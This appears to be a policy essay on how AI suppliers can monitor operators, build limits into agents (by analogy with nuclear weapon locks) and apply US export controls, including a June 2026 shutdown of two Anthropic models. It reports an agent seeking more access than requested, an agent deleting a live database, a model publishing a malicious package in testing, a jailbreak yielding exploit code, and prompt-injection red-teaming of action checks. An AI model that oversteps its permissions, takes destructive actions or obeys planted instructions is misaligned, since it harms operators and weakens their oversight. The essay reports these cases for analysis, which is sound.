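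Suppliers have publicised this monitoring mainly as a defence against misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years, including scammers and covert propaganda operations. In August 2025 Anthropic described banning a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic also has a tool, Clio, that groups conversations by subject and shows analysts a summary of each group, so they can spot patterns without reading individual chats. Early on, Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

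A few checks look for customers who need help, not just customers the supplier should ban. Developers sometimes publish their access keys by accident, which lets strangers use the model at the developer's expense. The code-sharing site GitHub scans for these keys and alerts Anthropic, which deactivates them. This works well because a published key is unmistakable and the remedy is the same whoever published it. OpenAI also looks for ChatGPT users in distress, and in October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Neither check assesses whether an operator can run an agent safely.

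Anthropic can also estimate competence, at least roughly, because it has already rated how well users understand their coding tasks and measured how many let the agent run with full automatic approval. A customer who has a poor rating and approves everything automatically may need a warning. Anthropic presented these findings as research on how people use its agent, not as a way to identify customers who need help.

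A supplier can also have the logs and fail to notice what is in them, as Anthropic's overlooked January break-in showed. Similarly, the State Department had the serial number of the missile that went missing.

### The bicycle shop as its supplier sees it

Suppose the shop connects its agent directly to the model supplier. The agent asks to merge 1,400 pairs of customer records, and the shop assistant approves them all in 23 minutes, about one a second. The supplier can measure the delay between each request and the database's reply, although it never sees the assistant approve the merges.

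| What the logs contain | Why it is worrying | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools include deleting any record | The shop gave it more access than it needs | The database blocks deletions separately |
| Each merge follows its request within a second | Nobody can compare two records that fast | Someone checked the whole list beforehand |
| The assistant refuses nothing | The assistant has stopped reading | All the merges are correct |
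| The agent has no tool for making or restoring a backup | A bad merge may be permanent | Another program makes a backup every night |

Each sign is weak by itself, and even all four together will flag some careful operators. As an invented example, suppose that 2,500 of a supplier's 50,000 small customers are in real danger of losing data. An alarm based on these signs flags 80% of them, or 2,000 customers. It also flags 10% of the other 47,500, or 4,750 customers. Only about 30% of the 6,750 flagged customers are in real danger. Any alarm for an uncommon problem will have this difficulty to some degree.

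The supplier should therefore choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is wrong. Suspending accounts would cut off 4,750 competent customers and might leave jobs half done, with some orders attached to the merged records and others to the old ones. It would be better to pause the agent after the fiftieth rapid merge, tell the owner that it is merging records faster than anyone could check them, and ask whether there is a backup from today. This delays an owner who has a backup by ten seconds and leaves an owner who doesn't with at most 50 bad merges to untangle instead of 1,400.

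This wouldn't always work. The owner could answer "yes" without checking, much as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and the supplier can't see whether the backup exists. A person at the supplier could phone each flagged shop, but at 15 minutes a call, 6,750 calls would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. A large AI company could easily afford that. It may still prefer not to check, because once it has flagged a customer as unable to use the product safely, it will find it harder to deny responsibility for what happens next.

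### Privacy, short memories and middlemen

Close monitoring reduces the privacy of the people in the database. A supplier that reads the agent's requests also reads the names, addresses and orders of customers who have never heard of the supplier. Most of the signs in the example can be detected without this. A program can record the types of tools, the number of merges and the delays without storing any names. This record would leave out an owner's message such as "how do I undo this?", but by then a warning would be too late.

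Some business customers pay for more privacy. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept developers' requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could have it keep nothing. Anthropic offered similar agreements. Under such a contract, a supplier can still screen each request as it arrives, which is enough to block a request for a weapon recipe. An unprepared operator is harder to spot this way, because a single code merge looks normal and the problem only shows over hundreds of them. The supplier would need permission to keep a few running totals after it deletes the text, and a bank or hospital might reasonably agree to that.

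A supplier sees even less when another company resells its model. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models from Anthropic and other developers on Amazon's computers, and Amazon has told customers that those developers can't see their prompts. Amazon can run its own checks, but the developer, which knows the model best, doesn't see how people use it. The shop is also likely to buy its agent from a firm that sells customer-support software. If that firm sends requests from 3,000 shops through one account, the model's supplier may see only a single busy customer and be unable to tell the careful shops from the careless ones.

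The Pentagon has the same trouble with middlemen. When other countries passed American weapons on to Ukraine, the inspector general found no inventory data for 30% of the items, because nobody was clearly responsible for telling the officials at either end. The software firm is the natural one to check on the bicycle shop, because it knows which shop is which, sees the assistant's clicks, and may have chosen the agent's permissions. A model supplier could make such checks a condition of resale, as the US government does when it requires consent before a buyer passes on a missile, but it would then have to verify that the software firm was doing them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses that bargaining power over anyone who runs a private copy.

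## Can safety be built into a dangerous technology before it is handed over?

A supplier that can't watch its customers can still build limits into the product before delivery. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. By 1960 the United States had stationed many of them with allied forces in Europe, and American officials had begun to worry about who could fire them.

### A lock for bombs on allied runways

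Shortly before John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, American inspectors toured air bases in Germany and Turkey. They found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs and ready to take off, with an allied pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said that if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he would shoot him, but Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the group, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

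Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies until plans for a lock were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In May 1962 his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the lock in a paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The lock could stop one deranged person from using a weapon, meet the legal requirement for American control, prevent soldiers from using a weapon without authority in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, which engineers had not yet developed.

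The lock became known as the permissive action link. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers fit a coded switch that keeps the weapon from working.
2. A headquarters keeps the code, away from the people who guard the weapon.
3. If the headquarters authorises use, it sends the code to the crew.
4. The crew enters the code, and the weapon can then be armed in the normal way.

Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, including those held by American forces. Wiesner expected this to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. But in 1974 the US defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no lock, and fitting the rest took two more years. The early locks used short number codes. Later ones permanently disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses or an attempt to get around the lock.

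A locked weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive. Wiesner called this a communication and management problem, and the shootdown of Flight PS752 shows how serious it can be. If the missile launcher in Tehran had needed a code from the coordination centre, the communication failure would have stopped it from firing at the airliner, but it would also have stopped it from firing at a real cruise missile.

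### Eight zeroes

Operators can also defeat a lock by making the code trivial. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the panel for unlocking America's Minuteman nuclear missiles had to be set to 00000000, and that every crew knew this. The US Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's evidence is strong. A 1973 manual put the switches at eight zeroes "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, pointed out that this was a separate control on launching the missile, not a permissive action link in the warhead. Both kinds of lock are useless if everyone knows the code.

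The Air Force finally introduced real codes because it wanted fewer crew members. That meant letting one of the two on duty sleep, which crews had been doing against the rules for years, and it needed something to replace the check that a second person awake provided.

A code stops only unauthorised people, but nuclear weapons also have devices that guard against accidents. A sensor in a missile warhead, for example, prevents arming until the warhead has gone through the acceleration, free fall and deceleration of a real flight. It protects against a mistake or a fire, whoever is in charge. A rule against bulk deletions without a fresh backup works on the same principle for the bicycle shop.

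### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Both countries would benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. It is less clear how much the designs improved Soviet control.

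The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a general argument on such cases in 2024. Some safety technology is so simple that an engineer can design it from the idea alone, such as putting a coded switch in the arming circuit. But a modern lock sits deep inside the warhead, so anyone who helps install it learns how the warhead works. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) summarises Ding's conclusion that sharing complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive information.

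Ding compares how the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with how it cooperated with China. From 1994 to 2005, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on the safety and security of warheads. A similar exchange with China also began in 1994, concentrating on the storage and monitoring of nuclear material, but it collapsed in 1999 despite the scientists' enthusiasm. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the Chinese as latecomers "eager to learn" and the Americans as eager to resume work with them.

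The exchange with China may instead have failed for political reasons. It ended amid the uproar over the Cox Report, in which a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. After that, few politicians wanted to defend visits between the two countries' weapons laboratories. But the accusation was about leaked secrets, which is the danger Ding's theory emphasises, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

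Fear of nuclear proliferation better explains why the United States refused to share the locks with Pakistan after 2001. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American officials decided that the law barred them from sharing the technology. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

The Soviet case supports Ding's argument, because if hostility alone decided who got help, the Soviet Union in the early 1960s should have been the last country to get it. But there are only a few cases, and the United States was the supplier in all of them. The locks also became more complex over the same decades in which the treaty came into force and the politics changed. Complexity is plausibly part of the explanation, but how large a part is unknown.

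### Six limits for an AI agent

An AI supplier can build in several kinds of limit, each of which prevents a different error at the bicycle shop.

**Restrictive default permissions** keep an agent from using access it doesn't need. Anthropic reports that when one of its employees asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to create a role with full control of the account, and the company's automatic check blocked it. Without such defaults, users have to set their own restrictions. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) had worked out rules for limiting their agents' permissions with no guidance from their employers.

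**Isolated test environments** keep experiments from damaging live data. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the platform used one database for previews, testing and the live app, heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported. Lemkin said he lost about 100 hours of work. Replit later separated the test and live databases for all new apps, and developers have to move changes into the live database manually, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. This prevents the error Lemkin encountered, as long as the app uses the databases that Replit manages. Replit tells customers to confirm this with three checks, including whether the app has another database connection. An owner who doesn't know what a database connection is may be unable to complete that check.

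**Spending and action limits** restrict how much damage an error can do. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the returns policy on a Friday evening and starts refunding every order. With a cap of $200 a day, the shop loses at most $600 by Monday morning. The cap works even if neither the agent nor the owner understands what is going wrong. Claude Code has a related limit, which makes it go back to asking the user after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. There is little public evidence on how well spending caps work or how often operators raise them.

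Asking people to confirm irreversible steps catches misunderstandings before they do harm, as long as the requests are rare enough that people read them. Anthropic's automatic check keeps them rare by handling most actions itself. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The check also missed some dangerous actions. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. A user who says "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, if the bicycle shop's owner asks the agent to "tidy up the customer list", she could lose 1,400 records. A better confirmation would state how many records the change affects and whether it can be undone.

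**Backups and undo** reduce the damage after every other limit has failed. Replit lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point in time. Lemkin's case shows that the operator also has to know the backup exists. His company, SaaStr, explained that the agent couldn't direct him to the right button because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Backups also can't recall an email that has been sent or a refund that has been issued.

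**Unlocking autonomy in stages** stops a beginner from giving an agent the whole job on the first day. The lowest stage might let the agent only propose a plan, a restriction that SaaStr says Lemkin had no way to impose on Replit. Some nuclear locks have a similar feature, a training code that gives a crew a realistic response without unlocking the weapon. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. A good supervisor would do the same, but these users chose their own pace. Their behavior doesn't show that a supplier can tell when the bicycle shop is ready for the next stage, and the number of months on an account is a poor measure of skill.

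### How often people switch the limits off

The best figures come from Claude Code in June 2026, when it still asked users by default before each risky action. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the requests switched off. About half of active users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were far broader than they looked, such as permission to run any Python program, which in practice allows the tool to do nearly anything.

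Clicking "don't ask again" for a harmless command is sensible, and an expert may safely turn off all requests on a disposable machine. The quarter of sessions with no requests at all is therefore a better measure of the problem than the 62%, although some of those sessions also belong to careful users.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people keep safety limits in place. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who had heard of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This may be because heavy users both hear more of these stories and approve more actions. But developers working on safety-critical software were also less careful than others for six of the seven types of action.

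In August 2026, Anthropic responded by starting to make the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its plans. While it is on, auto mode does not apply the broadest rules users have written for themselves. Users can still leave it by pressing two keys, so the design relies on making the safe setting less annoying. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. An employer can lock the setting for its staff, as the health company Garner did for 550 employees, but at the bicycle shop the person who would lock it is also the one tempted to change it.

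Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, and an AI model judged the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The difference is still in the same direction as in the company's experiment with planted commands.

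A separate test suggests that how much such a limit helps depends on the model behind it. Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to plant hostile instructions in material that coding agents would read. With all checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against an OpenAI model. With each company's automatic check on, the rates fell to zero and 5.83%. OpenAI's check therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, while Anthropic's had almost none to stop. The results deserve some caution because a competitor of OpenAI commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its check.

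### What fits on a checklist

Ding's distinction applies fairly well to AI. The advice to keep the test database separate from the live one is as easy to pass on as the idea of a coded switch. Any competitor could copy Replit's fix from news reports. Other methods lose most of their value when they are shared only as written descriptions.

| Safety method | What a supplier can publish | What needs people working together |
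|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A safe default for each common task | Working out what an unusual business needs |
| Backups | Instructions and a schedule | A rehearsal with the firm's own data |
| Automatic checks on actions | The design and the list of blocked actions | Finding the attacks and mistakes that get through |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | General procedures | Tests that involve weapons secrets |

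Anthropic has published a detailed design for its automatic check, which never sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get something approved. A less skilled developer could copy this feature, but finding the remaining weaknesses took a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks it had kept secret. Across both sets of attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. A checklist could include this kind of testing, but a developer would still need attacks to test with.

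Trust matters most when the less skilled developer is in a rival country. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research can expose secrets, let one side hide a weakness in shared software, or make a rival's AI more capable. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. They consider shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements best suited to cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly suggests that risk-management procedures and incident reporting are safer to share than technical work. It adds that contacts between experts now may make deeper cooperation possible later. Such contacts can continue after rivalry has derailed cooperation between governments, as when NTI, which works to reduce nuclear risks, held talks between American and Chinese nuclear security experts near Beijing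 in July 2026.

Secrecy is a minor problem between a supplier and the bicycle shop, which would gladly show a technician its database. But technicians cost money, and 50,000 shops would need a lot of them, so it makes sense to put as much as possible into the default settings and save human help for what is specific to each firm. A developer that builds its product on a downloaded model can build in the same published designs, but anyone with a copy of the model can remove them.

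### Do safer products attract less careful users?

A safer product may attract new users who would otherwise have stayed away and who may be less skilled than the existing ones. Permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, had a similar effect. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until the locks were planned, and American commanders came to accept them partly because they made it easier to spread weapons out in a crisis. Hatz describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

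Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the newcomers would have done without the safety feature. In the earlier example, the feature halves the error rate of 50,000 operators, cutting their serious errors from 2,500 a year to 1,250. Suppose another 50,000 less skilled operators join, and their error rate is 5% even with the feature, adding 2,500 errors. The total is now 3,750, which is 50% more than before the feature was introduced. But if the newcomers would have joined anyway, with an error rate of 10%, there would have been 7,500 errors without the feature, so it has halved the total.

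For AI agents, the evidence favours the second case. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025, and much of that growth came before auto mode became the default. Lemkin gave an agent access to his live database without any of the later protections. People seem to adopt agents mainly because they are useful and cheap.

The objection is stronger for existing users. Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though they may already have been the keener users. If the check reduced serious errors per change by as much as the flagged sessions suggest, the extra changes would cancel only a small part of that reduction. The bigger danger is that after a month without problems, the bicycle shop's owner connects the agent to the payroll as well, where the same error would do far more damage.

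## What happened when export controls were applied to AI?

Export controls restrict who can buy a product, while built-in limits make it safer for whoever buys it. The United States has applied export controls to AI since 2022, at first only to the chips used to train and run models. In June 2026 it applied them to two models that customers were already using, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

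### Chips and the companies that rent them

From October 2022, the US government tightened its controls on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the government later extended the controls to other places from which it thought buyers might pass the chips on to China. But a Chinese company that couldn't import the chips might still rent time on them in a data centre in another country.

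The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, acted to restrict such rentals in November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it was bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned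 buyers.

A rule that depends on what the exporter knows is vulnerable to a buyer who lies. Counting the chips afterwards wouldn't reveal who is renting them. There is little public evidence on how much smuggling the controls have stopped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It also cited a CSIS finding that the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The gap probably doesn't mean that there were fewer offenders to list, since the bureau wanted so much more money to catch them.

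None of these rules affects the bicycle shop directly, because it never buys a chip.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls from chips to models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, which would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their top speed.

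The rule also put countries into three tiers for buying chips. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, arms-embargoed countries got almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that this put western European countries in the top tier and much of eastern Europe in the middle one. Several governments in the middle tier objected.

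The training threshold measured how much computation went into a model, and the tiers reflected how much the US government trusted another government. Neither measured an operator's skill. A control on weights would also not have covered hosted access, because the weights stay with the supplier, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it was never tested. BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as the rule's end. American export law now has tighter rules for chips than it did in 2025, but no entry for the models that run on them.

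### Eighteen days in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | The White House issues an executive order that sets up voluntary government review of advanced models |
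| 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 23 | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

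The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered every foreign national, including U.S. residents and Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off all its customers. Its older models stayed available.

Checking passports at sign-up would not have fully solved this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that a foreign employee or contractor might reach the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent that passed requests along. A supplier that sees a single account for a software firm would have to know the nationality of everyone who uses the models through it.

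The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, set the terms of the partial release on 26 June in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter exempted the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, but he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

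### Was the danger real?

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

In Rozenshtein's summary of the government's account, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the model also had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which the official thought could take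 a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code. Anthropic argued that no model can currently be made to resist every jailbreak, so recalling one over a narrow jailbreak would stop all developers from releasing anything.

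On the public record, Anthropic has the better case. It made specific claims about named models, which others with access to the vulnerabilities could check. The government has not published its assessment. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and that such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards for Fable 5 and considered both extraordinarily strong.

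That doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic itself reported CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model. Mythos 5 was certainly dangerous in some circumstances, since it published a malicious software package during a badly isolated test. The government may also have had classified evidence. The dispute ended with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Such a quick and easy fix is surprising if the danger was as serious as Sacks said.

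Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. AI Frontiers thought it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because they were available. However, the government also put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which is some evidence against a simple vendetta. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners.

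### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell an individual company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, whereas a new regulation normally goes through public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House hearing that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

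Acting quickly is useful if the danger is real, since a working cyber weapon could be used before a consultation ends. But it also means that nobody outside the Commerce Department tests its reasoning beforehand. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what would make it lift the control. The department had published none of this information when it issued the order.

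Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government has an obvious reason to keep Mythos 5 from Chinese military intelligence, but it is much less clear how a regulation about particular countries can justify requiring a licence for a civilian in Toronto.

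Lawyers also doubted that an export had taken place. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The rule applies to a "release" of technology, such as handing over source code. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, the design or the code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally isn't an export, and companies had relied on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

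The government could answer that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing inside it, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the running version. By the same reasoning, letting foreign developers use a model probably isn't a release just because they could distill it.

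Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself qualify. This would support blocking dangerous answers. It gives less support to blocking a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless the government can't trust the filters to tell the difference. Whether it can depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

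Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. Even without a ruling, export controls remain a threat to developers. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in the voluntary reviews.

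### Allies and the lesson of GPS

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

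Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars and largely duplicated a service the United States provided for free.

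Russia and China would probably have wanted their own navigation satellites whatever Washington promised, since their armed forces could hardly depend on an adversary's. Europe's Galileo system is better evidence, because European governments had been American allies for half a century and still didn't want to rely on a signal they couldn't control. A promise not to cut off access is hard to believe from a government that still can, and in June 2026 the United States had just done so.

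Substitutes for an American AI model are much easier to get than substitutes for a set of satellites. Almost no country can match the best models, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open models for its most sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company can rent one. Several critics of the order therefore thought it would help China, whose developers publish many of the best open models. The Peterson Institute for International Economics argued this in *Fable of the Mythos Saga*. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called banning Fable while selling chips to China "a gift to China".

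These predictions will be hard to test because Chinese open models were already attracting customers by being cheap, as CEPA, another think tank, acknowledges. The 18-day interruption may have changed few decisions by itself. Customers who switch to Chinese models could also lose access to future ones, because Beijing could restrict them too.

Unlike switching from GPS to Galileo, switching from a hosted AI model to an open one can make accidents more likely. A firm that runs the open model itself takes over the supplier's work of filtering requests, keeping logs and installing updates, and it may have nobody who can do it.

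An export control could increase serious errors if foreign firms switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 firms use a hosted agent, 30,000 of them foreign, and 5% of firms make a serious error each year, for a total of 2,500 errors. After a ban on foreign use, the remaining 20,000 firms make 1,000. If all the foreign firms switch to the less safe model and 7% of them make a serious error there, they add 2,100 and the total rises to 3,100. If half of them switch and the other half stop using agents, the total falls to 2,050. With these figures, the ban increases serious errors if more than about 71% of the foreign firms switch.

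### Two shops and an engineer

Suppose the bicycle shop is in Leeds and an identical shop in Ohio uses the same agent. Nobody at either shop has ever restored a backup. Under the June order, the owner in Leeds needs a licence, but the owner in Ohio, an American citizen, does not. A Canadian engineer working temporarily in Ohio also needs one, even though the engineer could have set up both agents safely.

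The order made sense for its purpose. The Commerce Department was worried about hackers and foreign intelligence services, who are dangerous because they are skilled, so a test that let in only competent foreigners would have admitted the people it wanted to keep out. But the order, the most forceful use of export controls on AI so far, offered almost no protection against accidents. The companies whose models broke into other firms' systems during tests in 2026 were all American, and all of them would have passed a nationality check.

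The order made accidents more likely in one respect, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department exempted the foreign employees two weeks later.

The sudden shutdown was itself a risk. Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose automated work stopped mid-task. The bicycle shop's owner could have been left with 600 of her 1,400 merges done and no agent to ask about them. Her software might also have switched automatically to another model that interpreted her instructions differently. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for such fallbacks and to review a replacement before sending it their work, but that advice suits a firm with a compliance department better than a small shop. A regulator that wants to end access safely would let running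 jobs finish, or at least stop at a point where the operator can undo them.

### What would a licence condition about competence have to say?

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* observes that the supplier keeps control of a hosted model after the sale. A licence could therefore set different conditions for different uses instead of approving or refusing each customer outright.

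The condition has to name something an inspector can observe. Requiring that "the operator must be competent" would be useless, because almost every applicant would say yes and most would believe it. For the bicycle shop, the condition might be: "The supplier will not let an agent change more than 50 live customer records at once unless a member of the operator's staff has stopped the agent and restored a backup in a drill within the past six months."

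That sentence differs from the June order in nearly every respect. It does not apply to a shop whose agent only drafts emails. It requires a demonstration, which is harder to fake than a certificate, and it gives the duty to the supplier, which can enforce the limit in software.

| | The June 2026 order | A condition about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Foreign persons | Operators whose agents can do serious damage |
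| What the supplier has to find out | Nationality | Whether the staff can stop the agent and repair its mistakes |
| How long the answer stays valid | Usually for years | Until the staff, the agent's permissions or the model changes |
| What happens if the supplier doesn't know | Access ends | The agent may propose changes but not make them |

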